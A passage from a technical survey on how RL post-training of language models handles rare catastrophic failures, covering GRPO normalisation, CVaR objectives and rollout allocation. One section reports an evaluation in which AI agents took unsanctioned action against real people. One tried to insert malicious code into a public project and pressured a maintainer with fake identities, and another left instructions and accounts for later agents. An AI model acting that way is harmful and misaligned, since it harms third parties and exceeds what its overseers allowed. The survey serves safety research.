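Larger batches reduce the problem if many prompts involve the same choice. With 32 such groups per update and the same threshold, the average is −0.04, which points towards care but is only 2% of its unclipped size. Clipping also reduces the gradient from a batch with one catastrophe to the same size whether the loss is 10,000 or 100,000, so the update still doesn't reflect severity. Because clipping scales the whole gradient, it also shrinks the contribution of the other prompts in that batch by a factor of about nine.

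### Why pass-or-fail rewards hide the problem

Trainers adopted group normalisation largely on tasks with pass-or-fail rewards. *GradAlign* proves that for rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt's expected normalised gradient is the true gradient multiplied by a positive number, so normalisation does not reverse it. With only two reward values, all failures are equally severe, so normalisation cannot lose information about severity.

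The proof does not extend to three reward values, and *GradAlign* gives a counterexample with three equally likely answers that earn 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient is proportional to (−4, −1, 5), so it lowers the score of the middle answer. With groups of two, the normalised gradient is proportional to (−2, 0, 2) and leaves that score unchanged. Its direction is only somewhat wrong here, but it is reversed in the reckless example, which also has three reward values.

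For pass-or-fail rewards, normalisation can help with rare failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with very large groups, GRPO maximises 2·arcsin√s instead of the success rate s. This gives an improvement at success rate s a weight of 1/√(s(1−s)), which is about 16 times as large at s = 0.999 as at s = 0.5. At G = 16 the ratio is only 2, because a lone failure's advantage cannot exceed √15 in magnitude. Dividing by the group's standard deviation still strengthens that failure's advantage from −0.94 to −3.9. For a lone failure of any size in a group of 16, normalisation strengthens the signal if the loss is below about 4.1 and weakens it if the loss is greater.

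*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats the extra weight as a defect because prompts the model almost always solves get larger advantages than prompts it solves about half the time. The extra weight may be welcome to a trainer who wants to eliminate the last failures, but the same inflation applies to meaningless differences in reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. If a grader's scores contain some noise, that noise gives every safe group full-sized advantages, and a group with a catastrophe has hardly more influence than a safe one.

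### An experiment with overconfident forecasts

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models on a task that resembles the reckless example. The model forecasts the probability of a yes-or-no event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens 90% of the time, an overconfident forecast of 99% earns −0.01 when the event happens and −4.6 when it doesn't. An honest forecast of 90% earns −0.11 and −2.3. The overconfident forecast therefore scores slightly higher most of the time, but its average reward is lower because it scores much worse in the remaining 10% of cases.

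Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO trained models to be overconfident. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, the models learned to give the lowest available probability whenever the true one was below 50%, and the highest whenever it was above. The average gap between forecast and frequency was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The same pattern appeared in a language model of 4 billion parameters that predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, trained with 4 rollouts per prompt. Its gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same in both cases (67% and 68%), so someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

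Their explanation matches the reckless example. All forecasts in a group face the same outcome. When the likely outcome occurs, the rewards lie close together, so the division magnifies the small gain from overconfidence. The unlikely outcome spreads the rewards far apart, so the division shrinks the penalty. The bias also reinforces itself, because it grows as the policy becomes more confident.

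This is the closest available evidence that the reversal happens in real training, not only in theory, but it does not involve true catastrophes. The worst possible reward was −4.6, unlikely outcomes were not very rare, and each one affected the whole group instead of a single rollout. The distortion should be stronger with a loss of 10,000.

### Exponential risk

Another way to make training risk-averse is to average an exponential function of the reward. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, build such an objective into GRPO and call the result RS-GRPO. For each prompt it maximises

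(1/β) · log E[e^(βR)]

a measure also known as entropic risk. As β approaches 0, this becomes the mean reward. A large positive β moves it towards the best possible reward, and a large negative β towards the worst. They wanted the model to explore more, so they used positive values. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (1/β) · ( e^(βr_i) / m − 1 )

where m is the group average of e^(βr). RS-GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

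A risk-averse trainer would set β = −b with b above 0. If one rollout loses L and the others get 0, the failure contributes e^(bL) to the sum and each other rollout contributes 1. For a large loss, the failure makes up almost the whole sum, so its exponential is G times the group average. Its advantage therefore cannot go beyond

−(G−1)/b

and the others get at most 1/b each. At G = 16, the failure reaches 90% of the cap when bL is about 5. The table compares the resulting advantages with the two simpler rules.

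| Advantage of a lone failure at G = 16 | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | −3.9 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Mean subtraction only | −0.94 | −9.4 | −94 | −9,375 |
| Exponential, b = 2 | −2.1 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Exponential, b = 0.0001 | −0.94 | −9.4 | −94 | −14,547 |

Increasing b lowers the cap, so a severe lone failure counts for less, even though a larger b is meant to make the trainer more risk-averse. This happens because the sample is small. With the exact average in place of m, a catastrophe of probability 0.0005 would have an advantage of about −1,000 at b = 2. Using the group average amounts to assigning the failure a probability of 1/16.

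In the reckless example, b = 2 gives an average update of +0.18, towards recklessness, although the exact gradient of the same objective is −0.25. The average update points towards care only if b is below about 0.016. At that value, all losses above roughly 300 have nearly the same weight. Distinguishing a loss of 10,000 from smaller ones requires b near 0.0001, where the rule is almost the same as subtracting the mean and produces the same rare, huge updates.

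Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested only non-negative values of β, from 0 to 8. They trained five language models on mathematics problems and compared the results with GRPO's on six benchmarks. With β = 2, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose by about 4 percentage points on average. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 2 points for three of the models and stayed roughly level for the others. With larger values of β, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. The paper's theory predicts that beyond some value of β, each step improves the best action by less, which is the risk-seeking counterpart of the falling cap.

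On a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% of the test problems that GRPO solved every time were no longer solved every time under RS-GRPO, while only 1% moved the other way. Seeking risk made the model somewhat less consistent on easy problems. Reversing the sign to make the objective risk-averse might improve consistency, but this experiment can't confirm that. It also rewarded correct answers, so it didn't test how the method handles severity.

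### Reward clipping, ratio clipping, batch scales and filters

Several other steps in a training pipeline change the weight of a rare failure.

Reward clipping replaces every reward below a floor with the floor. This changes the objective, so larger groups cannot correct the distortion. In the reckless example, recklessness has the higher average clipped reward for any floor above −999. With a floor of −10, a reckless rollout earns 0.989 on average and a careful one earns 0, so even perfect optimisation would produce a reckless policy. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), a paper on ride-hailing, uses a smooth version of clipping that passes the normalised rewards through tanh to limit them to between −1 and 1. For a lone failure in a group of 16, this would reduce −3.9 to −1 and leave the other rollouts almost unchanged at +0.25 each. The failure would then have about a quarter of the combined weight of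 the others, whereas without tanh it would balance them.

GRPO uses PPO's ratio clipping, which compares a token's current probability with its probability at sampling. When the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%, and this fraction is the same for a mild failure and a catastrophe. If a failure has become more likely since sampling, its negative term remains active, as Li and colleagues show for a variant that clips whole responses. Clipping depends on the ratio before each step, so one very large gradient can still move the policy too far. Bereket and Leskovec found no systematic bias from clipping in their simulation, even with a very tight limit of 0.1%.

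Batch-level normalisation subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses it because its groups differ in size. *TRiMS* (2026), which shortens a model's reasoning, uses it because groups with a single success produced excessive advantages and unstable training. Since all groups share one divisor, a loss of 1,000 keeps 100 times the weight of a loss of 10 in the same batch. But a single catastrophe much larger than every other loss still determines the divisor. With the *C-GRPO* formula, its advantage is at most about √N in magnitude for a batch of N rollouts, or −22 for 32 groups of 16. The catastrophe also shrinks the task differences in all 32 groups instead of just its own. If all the groups are of the reckless kind, the average update is +0.37, which is still in the wrong direction.

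Groups with equal rewards have zero advantages, so filtering them out seems harmless. If catastrophes are the only source of variation on a prompt, the filter discards the safe groups and keeps the few informative ones. In the reckless example, the filter has almost no effect because nearly every group contains both kinds of behaviour.

The filter does harm in two other cases. Some pipelines, including RS-GRPO, filter out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. If the reward also includes a penalty for dangerous side effects, such a filter could discard a group of 16 correct answers, one of which had a catastrophic side effect. The other case is a prompt on which every rollout fails. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary rollout with the maximum reward before it computes the mean and standard deviation, so each rollout in a group of 16 identical failures gets −0.25. The group now contributes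 to the update, but the value is again the same for every L.

### Whether to keep the division

The best argument for normalisation is that it keeps update sizes predictable. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a document-parsing model, uses it to keep advantages comparable when one batch mixes several tasks. Removing it can hurt performance. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call tools with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With standard GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format. Without the normalising division, the average over five runs was 0%, and overall accuracy was about a percentage point lower.

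*SocialRL* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation. It shows that in large groups the standard deviation settles at a fixed value, so dividing by it only rescales the gradient, with a remaining bias proportional to 1/G. In the reckless example, that fixed value is about 224. In groups of 16, however, the standard deviation is about 0.5 when there is no catastrophe and 2,400 when there is one. The normalised update favours careful behaviour only with about 8,000 rollouts per prompt, so the result does not show that normalising is safe in groups of 4 to 64.

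The evidence against the division is broader, though most of it concerns ordinary rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without it, in a single diagnostic run. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved quality and variety when a reward model gave noisy, finely graded scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on agents, proves that normalisation amplifies gradient noise on prompts where rewards vary little. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies training that rewards answers partly for differing from one another. There, the division moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and policies trained on a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01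 of the predicted values.

Whether to normalise therefore depends on the rewards. If every failure is equally bad, normalisation preserves the direction of each prompt's gradient and gives rare failures extra weight. If losses differ by orders of magnitude, trainers should drop it, and Bereket and Leskovec's results suggest that it does harm even when the differences are much smaller. A trainer who needs a stable scale across tasks can instead divide by a constant chosen in advance for each task, which doesn't depend on whether the group contains a catastrophe.

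*GDPO* suggests a compromise, which is to normalise each reward separately before combining them. This method outperformed standard GRPO in the tool-calling experiment, with 81% correct formats. With a separate penalty for catastrophes, the task rewards would keep their full contrast even in a group that contains one. The penalty's advantage would still be at most √(G−1), but the trainer could multiply it by a weight that represents the severity. In the reckless example at G = 16, this weight must exceed 500 for the average update to favour care, and must be about 5,000 to match the true ratio of harm to benefit. At 5,000, a group with a catastrophe has an update about 1,250 times as large as an ordinary one, the same as when the trainer only subtracts the mean, and gradient clipping would shrink it in the same way.

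## How many rollouts does it take for a rare failure to change the policy?

In a simple model of training, each tenfold reduction in a failure's probability takes the same number of sampled failures as the previous one but ten times as many rollouts, because the failure is now ten times rarer. Training therefore removes common failures quickly and rare ones very slowly, even when every update is correct on average.

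### Catastrophes per step and per run

An update with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt uses 8,192 rollouts. The table shows how many catastrophes this produces if every prompt has the same catastrophe probability p and p stays constant.

| Catastrophe probability p | Average per update | Updates with none | Total in 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.2 | 0.03% | 8,192 |
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 44% | 819 |
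| 0.00001 | 0.08 | 92% | 82 |
| 0.000001 | 0.008 | 99% | 8 |

At p = 0.0001, only about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts contains a catastrophe, so a single group is not enough to estimate the risk. Many updates together can still train the policy to avoid it. The relative noise in their combined push against the catastrophe is about one over the square root of the number of catastrophes sampled. Sampling a hundred catastrophes takes about 122 updates and reduces this noise to roughly 10%.

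Summing updates helps only if their individual errors cancel, as they do when the trainer subtracts only the group mean. A longer run repeats the errors instead of cancelling them if it uses the standard CVaR gradient in groups of up to 20 at α = 0.05, or the normalised update in the reckless example.

Agent training produces far fewer rollouts. With 256 episodes per update, as in *Maco-RL*, a catastrophe with a probability of 0.0001 per episode appears about once every 39 updates.

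### Why the failure probability falls like 1/t

Suppose the policy chooses between a catastrophic action with reward −L and a safe action with reward 0. A single parameter θ, the log-odds of the catastrophe, controls the choice, so a small change in θ changes p by p(1−p) times as much. The mean reward is −Lp and its gradient is −Lp(1−p). Gradient ascent with learning rate η moves θ by η times this gradient at each update. Multiplying by p(1−p) again gives the change in p, which for small p is

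dp/dt ≈ −ηL · p²

where t counts updates. One factor of p comes from how often catastrophes occur in the sample. The other arises because a given change in log-odds removes a fixed share of p, which is a smaller amount when p is already small. The solution is

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) + ηLt

so after long training p is about 1/(ηLt), and each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. A toy experiment with RePULSe, a method that samples failures on purpose, shows the same slowdown.

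With sampled rollouts, each catastrophe lowers the log-odds of another by a roughly fixed amount c, equal to ηL divided by the number of rollouts in the update. Reducing the odds tenfold therefore takes 2.3/c catastrophes, whatever the starting odds. The table assumes c = 0.1, so each catastrophe lowers the odds by about 10%.

| Reduction in p | Catastrophes needed | Rollouts needed | Updates of 8,192 rollouts |
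|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 23 | 90,000 | 11 |
| 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 23 | 900,000 | 110 |
| 0.00001 to 0.000001 | 23 | 9 million | 1,100 |
| 0.000001 to 0.0000001 | 23 | 90 million | 11,000 |

These figures also assume that all prompts share θ. If the failure occurs on only one prompt and training on other prompts doesn't affect it, the 90,000 rollouts in the first row must all come from that prompt. This takes over 5,600 visits at 16 rollouts per visit.

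The 1/t curve is a known property of softmax policies. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that for rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of at most 1, the shortfall from the best policy eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. If the two actions earn 0 and 1, then Δ = 1, so p eventually stays above 1/(6t). The paper also finds that an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, speeds up convergence. In the two-action example the bonus would be counterproductive, because making a rare catastrophe more likely increases the policy's randomness.

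When actions share parameters, progress can be even slower. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) derives a rate that matches the one for separate parameters, but notes that its constant can be enormous and that convergence takes exponential time in the worst case. The constant is large if the best action becomes very unlikely at some point during training. A policy that is already safe 999 times in 1,000 starts far from this situation, but one that first learns to be reckless could end up in it.

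Group normalisation changes how fast the policy changes in the two-action example, but not the shape of the curve. If groups rarely contain more than one failure, it replaces L with √(G−1), the maximum size of a single failure's advantage.

Natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that it converges geometrically with exact gradients, so p, the probability of the catastrophe, would shrink by a constant factor per update. A sampled gradient, however, carries no direct information about the catastrophe until one occurs, which takes 1/p rollouts on average. Unless information comes from another source, the number of rollouts must grow at least tenfold with each tenfold reduction in p under any optimiser.

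### What a CVaR objective changes

When p is below α, a CVaR objective multiplies the gradient by 1/α:

dp/dt ≈ −(ηL/α) · p²

At α = 0.05, p falls 20 times as fast, but each tenfold reduction in p still takes ten times as long as the one before. Small groups can provide most of this speedup. The leave-one-out CVaR gradient gives the full 20-fold speedup for very rare catastrophes, and min@16 gives a 16-fold speedup.

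As with a higher learning rate, the noise grows along with the signal, and larger steps help only up to a point. A factor of 20 would raise c from 0.1 to 2, so a single catastrophe would lower the odds about sevenfold. Training would then consist almost entirely of waiting for the next catastrophe.

### Help and interference from other prompts

Language models share parameters across prompts, so training on one prompt can change the failure probability on another. If updates elsewhere change the log-odds of the catastrophe by h per step, the equation becomes

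dp/dt ≈ p · (h − ηLp)

If h is negative, p falls much faster once catastrophes are rare, shrinking by a constant factor per update instead of following the 1/t curve. With h = −0.01, p drops tenfold every 230 updates, even if no further catastrophe appears in the sample. h could be negative if training on other prompts often penalises the same dangerous habit.

When h is positive, p stops falling at h/(ηL). For example, if other prompts raise the log-odds by 0.1 per update, each catastrophe lowers them by 0.1, and each update uses 8,192 rollouts, p settles at about 0.00012, or an average of one catastrophe per update. h could be positive if a coding agent earns more reward by running commands without checking them on tasks where nothing can break, and carries the habit over to tasks where something can.

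Near-misses can help in a similar way. If the same parameter controls both a catastrophe and a milder failure that is 100 times as common and carries a hundredth of the penalty, the milder failures double the push against the catastrophe. Since both failures become rarer together, p still falls like 1/t. But penalising near-misses could also backfire, because an agent punished for attempting a blocked deletion might learn to avoid the block instead of the deletion.

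In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed harmful interference in ordinary training. They trained a model on mathematics problems that it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. After training, its success rate on a noticeable share of these problems was near zero, although its average had risen. With the same total number of rollouts, groups of 128 spread the progress more evenly across problems than groups of 8.

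### More prompts or larger groups

A fixed budget of 8,192 rollouts can cover many prompts with a few rollouts each, or fewer prompts with more rollouts each. The table compares three splits for a dataset in which 1% of prompts are dangerous and each rollout on a dangerous prompt fails with probability 0.01, so the overall catastrophe probability is 0.0001.

| Prompts × group size | Updates with no dangerous prompt | Updates with a catastrophe | Visits to a dangerous prompt that reveal its failure |
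|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 4 | almost 0% | 55% | 4% |
| 512 × 16 | 0.6% | 53% | 15% |
| 128 × 64 | 28% | 46% | 47% |

All three splits produce 0.82 catastrophes per update on average. With more prompts, fewer updates miss the dangerous prompts altogether. Larger groups reduce the bias of each prompt's tail estimate and are more likely to reveal which prompts are dangerous.

The split also affects variance. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error of an estimated average objective. Part of the error shrinks only with the number of prompts, while the rest shrinks with the total number of rollouts. If every rollout costs the same, their bound is lowest with one rollout per prompt. If each new prompt has its own cost, such as processing a long input, a refined version gives a best group size of about

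√[ (cost per prompt / cost per rollout) · (variance within prompts / variance between prompts) ]

or 1 if this is smaller.

For rare failures, most of the variance is within prompts. In the example above it is 100 times the variance between prompts, so the formula gives a group size of 10 if preparing a new prompt takes as many resources as one rollout. Even if preparation takes none, groups of 16 raise the variance of the average reward by only 15% compared with one rollout per prompt, and groups of 64 raise it by 62%. A risk-averse trainer can therefore use groups of 16 to reduce tail bias without losing much accuracy on the mean.

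Cheng and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts per update, rollouts per prompt (the group size) and number of updates, in training runs that took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The best group size rose with the total budget and then levelled off, at around 512 on the easier problems. On those problems, changing the group size changed the validation reward by up to 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for changing the number of prompts. On hard problems the two effects were similar, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

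These results favour larger groups than Tang and colleagues' bound does, but the bound concerns how accurately a sample measures a policy's average objective. The experiments involved repeated training on a fixed set of problems, where new prompts were limited and interference mattered.

The two-action model also favours small groups. Its t counts updates, so a fixed number of rollouts is better divided among many updates. Cheng and colleagues got their best results when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, a batch four times as large leaves p twice as high after the same total number of rollouts. Their analysis of a simple choice problem without shared parameters also favours more updates over larger groups. They attribute the opposite result in language models to interference.

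One of their measures, worst@4, is close to a tail objective. It is the share of problems on which all four responses are correct, which for pass-or-fail rewards is min@4. The best group size for worst@4 was larger than for getting at least one correct answer in four on the easier problems, and smaller on the hard ones. This suggests that larger groups help make an already capable model more consistent. However, the model initially failed at least 40% of the time even on the "easy" problems, and the worst of four corresponds to a tail level of 0.4, so the experiments don't show how group size affects a failure that happens once in a thousand rollouts.

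### What larger groups add to an update

Extra rollouts can be redundant. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SALT*, measured how much independent information the rollouts in a group contribute to the gradient. If u_i is the advantage of rollout i times its score, their effective sample size is

‖Σ u_i‖² / Σ ‖u_i‖²

which is high when the contributions point the same way and low when they cancel. They increased the group size from 2 to 256, and neither this number nor a measure of how many directions the gradients span grew in proportion. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so whatever direction all the scores share drops out of the update. Only the differences between rollouts remain, and additional rollouts often repeat differences that the group already contains.

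The saturation applies to kinds of behaviour the group has already sampled. A first catastrophe may contribute a new direction, and the chance of sampling a catastrophe still grows almost in proportion to G when pG is small. Adding rollouts can therefore be worthwhile for finding rare failures even after it has stopped improving the average reward.

SALT, the remedy that Chang and colleagues propose, could weaken this benefit. It identifies the dominant directions in the batch and reweights the advantages outside them, keeping only the positive ones. This raised accuracy on most of their benchmarks. But a catastrophe has a negative advantage, so if its gradient lies outside the dominant directions, SALT would remove most of its effect.

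Intermediate group sizes have another weakness, which Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, describe for rare correct answers. Let μ be the probability of any correct answer and τ the probability of a particular rare kind of correct answer. A group of N rollouts has mixed rewards, and so changes the policy, but misses the rare kind with probability

(1−τ)^N − (μ−τ)^N − (1−μ)^N

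For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the probability that a group has unequal rewards but misses the rare answer is 49% at N = 2, 92% at N = 8 and 53% at N = 64. Very small groups often have equal rewards, which leave the policy unchanged, and large groups are more likely to include the rare answer. At intermediate sizes, most updates reinforce the common answers and can take probability away from the rare ones.

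Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with group sizes N from 2 to 32 rollouts and found a pattern consistent with this. The chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts was 75.0% at N = 2, fell to 64.1% at N = 8 and rose to 70.1% at N = 32. Single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, from 36.2% to 39.2%. They present the sweep only as a qualitative comparison, because their theory does not predict where the minimum lies in a real model.

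The formula also applies to catastrophes if μ is the probability of any failure and τ is the probability of a catastrophe. When half of the rollouts fail and 1% are catastrophic, 92% of groups of 8 update the policy but contain no catastrophe. The consequences differ, however, because an update that lowers the probability of all unsampled behaviour also makes an unseen catastrophe less likely, which is desirable. When wrong answers have negative rewards and most of the sampled rollouts fail, the update can instead shift probability towards unsampled behaviour, which can make catastrophes more likely.

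Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − success rate)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so that groups with many successes count for less. With groups of eight rollouts, it raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%. This weighting is counterproductive for a trainer concerned with rare failures. At γ = 0.5, a group with 15 successes and one failure gets a weight of 0.25, which reduces the failure's normalised advantage from −3.9 to about −1.

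### Adaptive allocation of rollouts

Several methods from 2026 vary the number of rollouts per prompt. Most of them look for prompts with mixed results, to avoid groups with zero advantages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate how much each prompt contributes to the gradient's variance. For pass-or-fail rewards with mean subtraction, and assuming that rewards are uncorrelated with the size of the scores, the contribution is proportional to

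p(1−p) · (n−1)/n²

where p is the failure rate and n the number of rollouts. Their method predicts p from recent results and assigns rollouts to minimise the total. Under this formula, a prompt that fails half the time should get about 16 times as many rollouts as one that fails once in a thousand.

A more severe failure would change the allocation. If the rare failure lowers the reward by 10,000, the standard deviation of the reward on that prompt is about 316, compared with 0.5 for a prompt whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the same principle, the dangerous prompt would then get about 600 times as many rollouts. To apply the principle, the trainer would already need to know that the prompt is dangerous.

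In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) first sample a few pilot rollouts and then use the remaining rollouts on promising prompts. They reached GRPO's best accuracy with up to 1.9 times fewer rollouts, but their thresholds exclude rare failures from training almost completely. They skip a prompt if more than 75% of its pilot rollouts succeed and remove it from later epochs if all of them do. Suppose a prompt leads to a catastrophe in one of a thousand rollouts and succeeds in the rest. With eight pilot rollouts, it has a 99.2% chance of being removed at its first visit. If the catastrophe appears once among the eight, the success rate is 87.5%, so the trainer still skips the prompt and does not learn from the failure.

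*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) similarly drops prompts whose first few results suggest that all rollouts will agree, and samples new prompts instead. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and shifts rollouts towards the groups where they are most useful, reasoning that easy prompts gain little from more sampling. Both methods would probably move rollouts away from prompts with rare catastrophes.

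*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It gives more rollouts to prompts whose first results all agree, to look for a different result. In its example, which divides 16 rollouts among four questions, the two questions at risk of uniform results get 5 and 7 rollouts instead of 4. This is a better way to find rare failures, but the increases are far too small. With 7 rollouts instead of 4, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe rises from 0.4% to 0.7%.

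*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) spreads one rollout budget over the entire run and values each rollout according to how many its prompt has received so far. A risk-averse trainer could adapt this idea, because evidence of safety also accumulates slowly. At the usual 95% confidence level, 16 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%, and 160 with a rate of up to 1.9%. The trainer could keep sampling high-stakes prompts until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, instead of dropping them when they look solved.

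### Failure rates of real agents

Serious failures can be more common than one in a thousand. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on a cybersecurity task, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

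The failure rate varied between models. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an incident (3%), as did nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%). The remaining 44 runs had none, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6.6%.

These percentages do not transfer directly to training. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. Assuming independence gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15% for the overall rate, but the true uncertainty is larger because of this dependence.

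At a failure rate of 8%, about three in four groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one failure, so small groups provide plenty of examples. CVaR at α = 0.05 would be flat, but an update based on the mean or on min@k would still reduce failures.

The failure rate falls more slowly as failures become rarer. If each failure lowers the log-odds by 0.1, reducing the rate from 8% to 0.01% takes about 100,000 episodes, or 390 updates of 256 episodes. A further tenfold reduction takes another 3,500 updates. An evaluation as large as AISI's could confirm only the beginning of this decline, because even 122 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

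## Can other prompts and earlier training steps supply the missing tail data?

Data from other prompts and earlier updates can give a much more accurate estimate of where the tail starts than one group of 16 rollouts. The extra data does not make catastrophes more frequent, and the policy gradient still depends on current rollouts that fail. Combining prompts can also change the objective, because the worst 5% of all rollouts may come from a few prompts.

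### Per-prompt and pooled CVaR

Per-prompt CVaR takes the tail average within each prompt and then averages over prompts. Pooled CVaR takes one tail average over all prompts and rollouts together. The pooled value is never higher, and the threshold form of CVaR gives a short proof. For a prompt x, let

φ_x(c) = c − (1/α) · E[max(c − R, 0) | x]

The CVaR of this prompt is the maximum of φ_x over c, so each prompt has its own best threshold. Pooled CVaR has to use one threshold for all prompts. Whatever threshold c it uses, φ_x(c) is at most the prompt's own maximum, and therefore

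pooled CVaR = max over c of E_x[φ_x(c)] ≤ E_x[max over c of φ_x(c)] = average per-prompt CVaR

The two are equal if a single threshold is best for every prompt. The table shows three cases at α = 0.05, in which a failure has reward −L and every other outcome has reward 0.

| Failures in the dataset | Pooled CVaR | Average per-prompt CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails with probability 0.005 | −0.1L | −0.1L |
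| One prompt in 100 fails half the time, the rest never | −0.1L | −0.01L |
| One prompt in 100 fails 10% of the time, the rest never | −0.02L | −0.01L |

In the first two rows, 0.5% of all rollouts fail, so the pooled value is the same. Per-prompt CVaR is much milder in the second row because the bad prompt's tail cannot be worse than −L, and that prompt makes up only 1% of the data. Because of this limit, per-prompt CVaR does not improve between the second and third rows, although the bad prompt fails a fifth as often. The pooled objective is therefore better for a trainer who wants to reduce total harm, provided each prompt is as common in training as in use. Per-prompt CVaR suits a trainer who wants consistent answers to each prompt and accepts that some prompts are harder.

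Pooling requires rewards to be comparable across prompts. Suppose that 10% of a coding agent's tasks are so hard that every rollout gets 0. On the other tasks, 2% of rollouts leak a password and get 0.2, and the rest get 1. The worst 5% of all rollouts are then all failed attempts at hard tasks. Pooled CVaR is 0 whether or not the agent leaks passwords, so its gradient does not discourage leaks. By contrast, average per-prompt CVaR would rise from 0.61 to 0.9 if the leaks stopped. If a leak instead got a reward of −10, leaks would be the worst rollouts in the pool, and pooled CVaR would be −3.6.

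A lenient or strict grader also affects the two objectives differently. Adding the same constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the per-prompt gradient unchanged, but it can move the whole prompt into or out of the pooled tail. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before pooling would remove this effect, but it would also hide a prompt on which the policy always fails, since none of that prompt's rollouts would be below average.

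### How much data a pooled tail provides

An update with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt has about 410 rollouts in its worst 5%, compared with 0.8 in a single group. That is enough data for the standard CVaR gradient, which is always zero in groups of up to 20 rollouts. If each rollout fails independently with probability 5%, the plug-in estimate understates the tail loss by about 2% for the whole batch, compared with 44% for one group of 16.

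However, rollouts for the same prompt are not independent draws from the pooled distribution, which matters when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt fails with probability 0.005, the batch contains 41 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 16% of the average. If one prompt in 100 fails half the time, the average is still 41, but the standard deviation rises to 45% because the batch contains only about five of the bad prompts. The trainer would need more prompts to reduce this variation, since more rollouts for the same five would hardly help.

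Pooled CVaR still has flat stretches. On mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1, usually far more than 5% of all rollouts are wrong, so pooled CVaR stays at 0 even if the model improves slightly. Methods for language models have dealt with this by using graded rewards or by combining several answers into one score.

### Risk-Averse RLHF

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2024) takes the first approach, with graded scores for sentiment and toxicity. Its method, Risk-Averse RLHF, adds a selection step to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each update, it draws B prompts, generates one completion for each, and runs PPO on only the B′ completions with the lowest rewards.

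The number B′ shrinks during training. It equals B for the first i₀ updates, so that the model also learns from good completions. After that it falls linearly until it reaches a fraction α of the batch:

B′ = ⌈ B · max(α, 1 − K(i − i₀)) ⌉, with K = (1−α) / (⌈ρM⌉ − i₀)

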